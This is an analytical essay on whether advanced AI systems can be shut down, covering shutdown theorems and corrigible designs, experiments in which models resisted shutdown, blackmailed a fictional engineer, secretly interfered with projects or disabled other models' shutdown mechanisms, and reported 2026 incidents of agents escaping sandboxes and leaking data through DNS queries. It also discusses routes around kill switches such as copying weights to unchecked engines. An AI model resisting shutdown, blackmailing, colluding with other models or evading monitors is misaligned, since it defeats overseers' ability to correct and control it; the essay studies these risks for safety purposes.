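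Thorstad shows that the theorems don't prove what some people have used them to prove. He is arguing against people who predict catastrophe, and in that debate they have to supply the missing assumptions. But a laboratory that says it should be left alone because its machines can be switched off is making its own claim, and gaps in Thornley's argument don't show that the claim is true.

### Agents designed to stop

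Thornley hopes to avoid the conclusion of his Second Theorem by giving up completeness. His agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. It would prefer five facts to four in a short run, but it would have no preference between four facts in a short run and five in a long one.

Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, but someone who can't rank nursing against composing won't change her mind for a pound. An agent that can't rank short runs against long ones has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, however many facts it might yield.

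Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, to train such agents. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game longer. The training reward discouraged them from favouring any one length. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the agent chooses length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. The agents learned to score close to the maximum while collecting nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had.

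Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their job. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one yields two. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages only 50.5. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of game but ignores its power to change the length.

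Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their best defence is that the loss of performance arises when the agent decides how long to continue, and people could make that decision instead. That may not be enough for a robot that has to recharge itself, unless designers can teach it to treat a flat battery differently from a shutdown. But a laboratory studying a dangerous system might accept a large loss that a company selling the same system would not.

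*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead proposes ranking shutdown instructions above every task. The ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match, so no success at a task could make up for evading an instruction. The agent would want to shut down only when told to. Benavoli and colleagues admit that the ranking would be hard for machines to learn from examples of human preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a related design by Aran Nayebi that doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

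If an agent gives instructions absolute priority, even a tiny reduction in the chance of missing one outranks all other work, so the agent may spend its whole day checking for messages. Designers could tell it to ignore very small risks, but they would have to decide how small, and an agent that misjudged a risk might ignore one that mattered. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers another way to modify an agent's goal. The method is meant to satisfy most of the conditions that Soares and his colleagues set, and it has an extension for agents that create other agents.

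The most unusual proposal is to make shutting down the AI's main goal, with useful work as its second goal if it can't shut down. Conitzer (2026) develops this idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, after earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, and later by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. Engineers would put the AI inside two nested sandboxes with an off button between them, and make the inner one just weak enough for any dangerously capable system to escape. For example, an AI that could reach the open internet could shut itself down by visiting a particular website, while a weaker one would have to do its work.

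Under this scheme, the agents that got out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 might have pressed the button instead of attacking Hugging Face, provided that training had given them that goal. But a machine might seek shutdown in a harmful way. Thornley's First Theorem implies that it will try to get the button pressed, and frightening the staff could be an effective method. Conitzer therefore wants the button to be the quickest and easiest way for the machine to get shut down.

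Conitzer also sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI, but it needs strong assumptions. The proof assumes that engineers will anticipate every dangerous ability, ensure that a weaker version of each one opens the inner sandbox, and test a system at that weaker level before building a dangerous one. It also assumes that this system will press the button at once and that people will then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer fears that they would instead strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. OpenAI's repairs and restarts in 2026 suggest that he is right to worry, although those sandboxes had a different purpose.

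### From theorems to real systems

The theorems support the main reply to Zador and LeCun, which is that an ordinary goal can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct.

How often real systems would interfere is a separate question. Today's language models may break several of Thornley's conditions, because they don't always behave as if they had one stable set of preferences, and a change of wording can change what they choose. But not every inconsistency makes an agent easier to stop. An inconsistent agent might still disable the button some of the time, and Thornley can't see how breaking the fifth condition, for example, would help.

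Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, people have to be sure that it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions, and they have to look for a condition whose breach would help keep the agent safe to shut down. A laboratory could state in its safety case which condition its model breaks. It might claim that the model has a preference against tampering, or that it can't think far enough ahead for tampering to be worthwhile, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence of that claim.

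Some of these claims will become harder to defend as models improve. Companies want agents that can distinguish good results from slightly better ones and work patiently for days, and Thornley's Second and Third Theorems link both qualities to caring whether the shutdown button is pressed. But companies also train their models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. The theorems can't be used to predict which training will have the stronger effect on a particular model, so researchers have begun to test models by threatening to shut them down.

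## What shutdown experiments on language models show

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive of these tests. They gave thirteen language models mathematics problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Their paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

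Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt the work.

When the researchers instructed the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's fell only to 72 per cent. When they added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task, the model still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Only an instruction giving shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2 per cent. *Existential Indifference* cites a rate as high as 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction not to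 interfere. The figures probably come from different conditions, since Schlatter and his colleagues varied both the wording of the instruction and whether it came from the user or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

Even a 2 per cent rate of resistance could be a problem, because if a laboratory had to stop 1,000 agents that each resisted at that rate, about 20 would carry on.

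### Survival, task or confusion

A model might resist shutdown because training has given it something like a drive to survive, because it puts its task first, or because its instructions are unclear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tried to distinguish these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own version of the experiment. Their standard for compliance was stricter than Palisade's. The model had to request the next problem immediately, which would shut it down, and trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure.

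Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when a message told it beforehand that it might receive a shutdown notice and must comply. The researchers then added that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. They included the second point because in some runs the model had done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. With both additions, Gemini complied every time.

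Two further experiments tested more directly for a survival drive. In one, the clearer instructions also warned Gemini that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The other used the original instructions but sent the shutdown notice only after Gemini had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in every run of both. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same, in 500 runs of each. A strong drive to survive should have appeared in these experiments, because a model that has finished its work has as much to lose from shutdown as one that hasn't.

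Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. But "ambiguity" could mean that a model fails to understand a request, or that it understands the request and gives it less weight than the task. The Grok 4 results suggest that the second sometimes happens, because Grok 4 usually resisted even when told to allow shutdown with problems unfinished, an instruction that is hard to misread. Schlatter and his colleagues also attribute the resistance to the unfinished task, as their paper's title indicates.

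The DeepMind researchers didn't test Grok 4, so we don't know whether their wording would have worked on it. They did try Palisade's clarified instructions in their own set-up and found them less effective than the DeepMind wording. That supports their view that the models were sensitive to wording and had no fixed aim of surviving. It is less reassuring for someone who has to write instructions for a new system and can't make repeated attempts.

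### Blackmail

In Anthropic's best-known test, described in its report on Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes, testers gave the model access to fictional emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values and being more capable.

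Anthropic later tested 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The set-up was very artificial, since a real office assistant would seldom find plans to replace it and its manager's secret in the same inbox. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says the models behaved this way when it was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals".

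An unfinished task doesn't fully explain these results. A reader commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed to a variant in which Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have exactly the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, others that they had served the company well or that nobody could verify the claims about the new system. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

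Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a Google DeepMind team came to a different view in March 2026. The team found that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that it almost disappeared without them. Businesses almost never used such language in practice. The team's finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's variant, unless the two teams' models or scenarios differed in a relevant way.

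Results on the original test, at least, have improved greatly. *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in it. But Anthropic had earlier declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of the test. According to a passage quoted by Willison, the model had often said that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

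Models still fail in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model worked on a fictional research project that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The records showed that the other model had already objected and that the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so once. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Anthropic says never blackmail, overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs but told them what it had done.

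Nobody was trying to switch these models off, so the results bear only indirectly on shutdown. Lynch and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as a ranking, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted those scenarios to particular models. But the same family of models can behave very differently when the story changes, so a zero on the blackmail test may not carry over to other scenarios.

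### Protecting another model

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, tested whether models would protect each other. They gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, either marking another model's work or managing the server that held its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions didn't mention protecting the other model, and according to Song they didn't stress the importance of the task either.

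Kahn reports that all seven models sometimes protected the other model. Some gave it better marks than it deserved. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected more openly, refusing work that would lead to the other model's shutdown and saying that this would be unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent without one.

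*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from later in 2026, confirmed the direction of the main effect but not its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The Californian team had also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model.

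The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low mark. Across the four models tested, there was no significant difference in how much they protected people and machines, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty among AI systems. Models may have learned from human writing, or from safety training, that it is wrong to get a colleague dismissed, and applied this too widely, as a kind supervisor might. The replication doesn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a laboratory can't rely on one model to decide when to stop another if that model is too lenient.

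The effect of capability also varied between experiments. Within one family of Qwen models, the larger ones generally protected others less, though not at every step up in size. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted shutdown most. Neither result alone is enough to forecast how a thinking machine would behave.

### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tried to make shutdown tests more like everyday use. They took recorded sessions of agents doing software work, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and observed the agent's next response. The messages gave reasons such as an emergency elsewhere or a cancelled task. An agent could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check a digital signature to verify that the message came from its operator.

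The main experiment had 63,000 trials. Seven models each faced six versions of the message, at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions. Overall, the models failed to stop 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with real developers.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid a false order to stop in a file or search result that the agent would read while working. The correct response was to ignore the order. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

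| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

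The last column shows why a low failure rate isn't always good. An agent that stops for anyone who tells it to is easy to sabotage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the false orders. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them, but without a signature to check, it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check a signature, it obeyed every genuine order in this set. Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance may therefore have been reasonable caution about a message from a stranger.

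Caution doesn't explain all the failures. In the developers' conversations, about six in ten came after the agent had checked the signature and received confirmation that the order was genuine. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

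These failures are milder than those in Palisade's experiment, because an agent that keeps working after a request hasn't disabled anything, and an operator who controls the computer can still end the process. But the test would miss a more serious kind of resistance. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would get a perfect score.

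The Grok results do not establish a trend, because the two experiments measured different behaviour in different circumstances. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 72 per cent of Palisade's runs despite an instruction to comply, while Grok 4.6 failed to stop in less than 1 per cent of the trials with a signature check. The Claude blackmail figures come from the same test repeated over time, and they have fallen from as much as 96 per cent to zero. However, models of 2026 have failed in scenarios that nobody had tried in 2025.

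### Recognising a test

Some of the models evidently treated the situation as a possible test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used another model to classify what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. In 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply, it wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. When it was warned about shutdown beforehand, it failed much less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures. In the discussion below their post, the researchers compare the model to an escape-room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early. The player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

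A model that recognises a test may resist shutdown more than it otherwise would, or it may behave better, as Anthropic feared with Haiku 4.5. Suppose a hypothetical model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always stops in those. If it fails to stop in 1 per cent of all tests, it fails in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognise.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which effect is larger. In 12 of its 20 runs in the fictional research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues note that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

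Using real conversations may make tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. After the order to stop, the benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, while the developers' conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use. However, the tested models may have noticed different clues from the judges.

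### How far the results carry

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He denies that this tells us much about whether a model would resist in a catastrophe. He has four reservations about using Palisade's study to argue that it would.

One objection is that the models weren't doing any significant harm. This seems right about the mathematics problems and the interrupted software work. It applies less well to the blackmail scenario, where models were willing to hurt a fictional person to avoid replacement. Nobody has shown that a model would stop in a catastrophe, and a convincing experiment would be hard to design because the catastrophe would have to be fake.

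Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. This objection is weaker now that later experiments have used many tasks and several kinds of request. They show that resistance occurs outside Palisade's set-up, but the rates in ordinary work were mostly low when the agent could verify the order.

His third reservation is that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky. He thinks many of the results for the other twelve models are evidence against widespread resistance. By late 2026, the failures no longer came mainly from one developer. Grok 4.6 did fairly well with the signature check, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi did worse.

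Thorstad cites the DeepMind experiments as evidence that resistance disappears when people make the request and the reasons for it clear. It did disappear for the three models in that environment, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They also say that accidents remain a risk when an agent meets a situation its instructions don't cover.

A common reply to this is that resistance matters whatever its motive. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, made the point about OpenAI's o1, which had tried to escape in a small percentage of tests that told it to achieve its goal at all costs. She argued that a system can do this without being conscious or wanting anything, and that some users were bound to write prompts like that. DeepMind's finding that businesses almost never do is only a partial answer, because rare prompts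 can still be numerous when millions of people use a model. Song likewise told Kahn that people need to monitor these systems closely whatever the mechanism turns out to be.

Readers argued about this below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. One thought that the experiments had shown what instrumental convergence predicts, and that the models stopped resisting shutdown only when an explicit instruction outweighed their reason to stay on. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful thing a model might find useful. A defender of the post replied that if plain instructions can control a model's goals, developers could tell it never to do anything they would disapprove of if they fully understood the action. But when asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance in the experiment, the defender said no, because the model couldn't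 tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

The reply is right about the moment of shutdown, when knowing that an agent resisted only because it was completing its task doesn't help the operator stop it. But the cause matters a great deal for preventing the next failure. If the instructions left the order of priorities unclear, a laboratory can write a clearer one and test it, but this may have no effect if training has given the model a goal of its own. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal in the instructions, so Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to pursue a bad goal. Such tests could show whether a clear and verified order to stop still works when nobody has told the model to carry on.

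## Whether people could stop a system in time

A model that always obeys a verified order to stop is safe only if somebody gives the order soon enough. People have to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop it, find someone with the authority to do so, and reach every running copy. The shutdown assumption holds if

time to notice + time to decide + time to get authority + time to reach every copy < time the system needs to do serious harm.

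People can fail to stop even an unintelligent system in time. On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same error on those servers.

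### Three delays at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026. Staff started stopping the tests eight days later, on July 19, because of a different alarm. Counting only those eight days understates the delay, since one of the company's teams had seen agents using the message board in late May.

In September, a research model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and used DNS queries to contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Computers use DNS to look up the numerical address that goes with a site's name. A program can hide a short message in the name it looks up and receive another in the reply, even when web pages are blocked.

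A second model, which was monitoring the run, detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run continued until staff stopped it manually about 2.5 hours later, NDTV reports. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and said that the run's failure to stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

That confusion is understandable. People who expect a machine to stop itself in an emergency may conclude that there is no emergency if it keeps going. Under OpenAI's rule, a run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The rule might not help in a case like this, because somebody did acknowledge the alert.

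On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. The company says a job becomes unable to make further progress within 35 seconds of an order to stop it.

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face | Staff start stopping the tests | About 8 days |
| September | Reviewer acknowledges the alert | Staff stop the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |
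| Control Room | System receives an order to stop | Job gets no more output from the model | At most 35 seconds |

July's eight days and Control Room's 35 seconds cover different stages of stopping a model, so the ratio between them, about 20,000 to one, doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI has become. Almost all of July's delay came before anyone at the company knew about the intrusion. September's came after the alert, while people were deciding what to do and then doing it. The 35 seconds begin once a person or a monitoring program has given the order to stop. If OpenAI had had Control Room in July and nothing else had changed, the agents would still have had about eight days.

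The monitoring model could have made much more difference in September. The Insider reports that it can order Control Room to stop a job without waiting for a person. If it had done so at once, the run could have ended within a minute, but the confusion might have lasted just as long as it did if the model had left the decision to the reviewer.

Whether a delay is short enough depends on how fast the system works. The July agents took less than 13 hours to turn a foothold at Hugging Face into wide administrative access. Eight days is nearly 15 times that long, 2.5 hours is about a fifth of it, and 35 seconds is less than a thousandth. If future agents worked 100 times as fast, they would need about eight minutes, so a delay like September's would be far too long, but 35 seconds might still be short enough. At 1,000 times the speed, they would need 47 seconds, and with a 35-second delay, an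 order given at the start would arrive after most of the attack was over.

### What Control Room can stop

In the system described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a researcher's job first gets an identification number from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitor has Control Room mark its number as terminated, and the engine then refuses its requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because of caching, which lets engines rely on a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

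This design deals with much of the resistance in the shutdown experiments. Palisade's models could interfere with a shutdown script on the computer they were working on, whereas Control Room works without relying on the model or the researcher's code. It also "fails closed", so if Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. A model that crashed it would therefore stop both itself and everyone else's work.

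The model would do better to find an engine that doesn't check. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. It has reason to, since agents gained full control of one of its research clusters in July. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had already asked for kill switches in the hardware. He said that much safety work takes place in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware".

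Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a sequence in which the researcher's code keeps running after the stop but gets no more answers from the model. A program that the model had written and launched on someone else's server might keep running too. Control Room also can't recall a sent message or make a stolen password secret again.

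The 35 seconds is also OpenAI's own figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms. An outside evaluator could check the time quite easily by ordering surprise stops on harmless jobs. A more useful test would measure how long it takes anyone to order a stop after a harmless job begins to imitate an attack.

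### Reasons not to press the switch

A company that switches off a commercial system stops earning money from it, so it could be strongly tempted to keep the system running. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let federal officials order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. A company earning more than that from one system would lose more money by shutting it down than by paying the fine. The government could also take the company to court, but the fine alone would be a weak deterrent for the very largest companies.

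Customers may object even more strongly than shareholders. If a hospital relies on a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, switching the model off could hurt patients within hours. For such cases, the bill would have officials consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That works only if someone has kept the backup ready and staff still know how to use it.

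Defenders of laboratory research are right that stopping an unreleased model is much less disruptive than stopping a product, because it has no customers and no hospital depends on it. But the laboratory itself may depend on it. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so a complete stop would halt much of the company's engineering. If a company also uses models as monitors, as OpenAI does, stopping all its models at once would remove the tools it uses to find out what went wrong.

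People may more often wait because they doubt the alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one research run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs it would raise about 101 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. A reviewer who ignored every alarm would be right about 99 per cent of the time, so colleagues would probably come to trust that reviewer's judgement.

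Now suppose that each stop costs $1 million in lost work, and that a dangerous run does $1 billion of damage if nobody stops it. Stopping at every alarm costs $101 million and prevents an average of $990 million in damage, so society should want the company to do it. But if outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the damage, stopping saves the company only $99 million, slightly less than it spends. Its managers could therefore ignore the alarms and still be acting in their own interests.

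People could stop a system more readily if each stop were less disruptive. After problems with a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI introduced a monitor that pauses a suspicious session and lets the user continue if the alarm was false. A pause of a few minutes disrupts so little that people can tolerate many false alarms. But the user, who wants the work finished, decides whether an alarm was false. A laboratory could let any worker pause a model but leave restarting it to a supervisor, as a factory can with its production line.

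Monitoring a system for problems also costs money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to pass this cost on directly to customers. A company pays for monitoring every day, whether or not anything happens, so managers under pressure may be tempted to cut it after a quiet year.

Competition may also discourage developers from pausing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that shared standards were needed so that progress could continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*. The same day, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The wait gives staff time to find faults before they come to depend on the model, but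 it also gives competitors two weeks to gain ground. One such delay may not matter much, but waiting before using every new model could matter if progress speeds up.

### A claim against being switched off

Some people might hesitate to shut the machine down out of concern for it. If it were conscious and wanted to continue, ending it might wrong it in something like the way killing a person does. Staff who had worked with it for months might believe this more readily than outsiders.

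In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. The company explained that the models might have morally relevant interests, that some users become attached to them, and that models that expect replacement have behaved badly in tests.

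FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as complaining that people at Anthropic treat Claude "as if it's a human being". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, raised a more serious objection in December 2025, when he told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake because people would then not be allowed to shut them down.

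Bengio is right to worry, but a right to life doesn't usually stop people from restraining someone who is dangerous. A person with full legal rights may still have to stay in quarantine if he has a dangerous infection. Even if a machine had a claim against being destroyed, people could pause it while it was endangering others. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights makes a pause easier to justify, because somebody could restart the model later. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights of any model that officials ordered it to shut down. This provision seems meant to preserve evidence, but it would also protect the model from deletion.

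Pausing a machine and storing its weights is only a partial answer, because a pause that nobody ends is hard to distinguish from death, if the machine can die at all, and the weights can be stolen. It is also unclear whether any moral claim would belong to each running agent or to the weights. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board in July. If each running agent has a claim, stopping them all might be far worse than stopping one person, but closing an ordinary chat would also be grave. If only the weights matter, stopping all of those agents while keeping the weights might harm nothing.

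Bengio's warning matters most when time is short. If officials had to hear the machine's case before stopping it, getting authority could take months instead of minutes, and a machine good at persuasion would be arguing for itself. The Kill Switch Act deals with companies' rights by letting them appeal afterwards. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime. Legislators who wanted to protect machines could also put the appeal after the shutdown.

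### Every copy

Control Room can stop a model only on engines that check for its permission. If somebody steals the weights, or a model manages to copy them, the copy will run on an engine without this check, and Control Room won't be able to stop it.

Copying a model takes time, though perhaps not much. On 1 December Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone may download and modify. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size fills 1.1 terabytes, which would take about 15 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second. A secret model of the same size, with access to its weights and a connection that fast, could send out ten copies in the 2.5 hours that the September run continued. In 35 seconds it could send about 4 per cent of one copy, which would be useless on its own. The September model probably could not have sent out copies, because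 it had only a narrow channel to the internet. A laboratory can slow copying by limiting how much data may leave its network, as Lampson suggested for covert channels.

A stolen copy also needs hardware to run on. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Ergo needs about 14 Nvidia H100 chips to hold it in memory. That is a lot of equipment for a thief to hide, but very little for a data centre. It is also within the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites.

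Once a model's weights are released, its developers can't recall every copy. Ergo's developers can stop offering it tomorrow, but they can't delete it from other people's computers or stop them from removing its restraints. This matters for research too, because scientists commonly release weights to let others check their results, and a laboratory that does so can no longer switch the system off. Today's released models are probably not dangerous enough for this to be a disaster, but nobody could honestly assume that a thinking machine released in the same way could be shut down.

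In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three last resorts against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world, and found none dependable. Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below, try to shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to hunt the hostile one or occupy the computers it needed.

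An electromagnetic pulse would destroy much of what people were trying to save, might miss protected computers, and could start a nuclear war if another country mistook it for an attack. Shutting down the internet would be hard because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central switch, and a copy of the AI could keep running on a disconnected machine. Programs released to hunt the AI would themselves have to be capable and hard to remove, so they might create the same problem again.

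Deciding whether to use these options is difficult too. A government might accept the loss of one company's model on weak evidence, but it would want to be almost certain before cutting off every bank and hospital from the internet. It would probably wait, and the AI would spread further in the meantime. So stopping a system is least disruptive before it leaves the laboratory, which is also when the people running it have the least evidence that they need to stop it.

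### Who the laws would reach

The most detailed American proposal is the Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order, and officials would then check that it had.

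According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to introduce it again, though by then Lieu will be one of the leaders of a Democratic majority in the House.

The draft bill would generally not cover unreleased research models. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computation to develop, but only if the company offers them to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A research model that nobody outside can use meets neither of the last two conditions, however dangerous it is. The bill also exempts organisations that use or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

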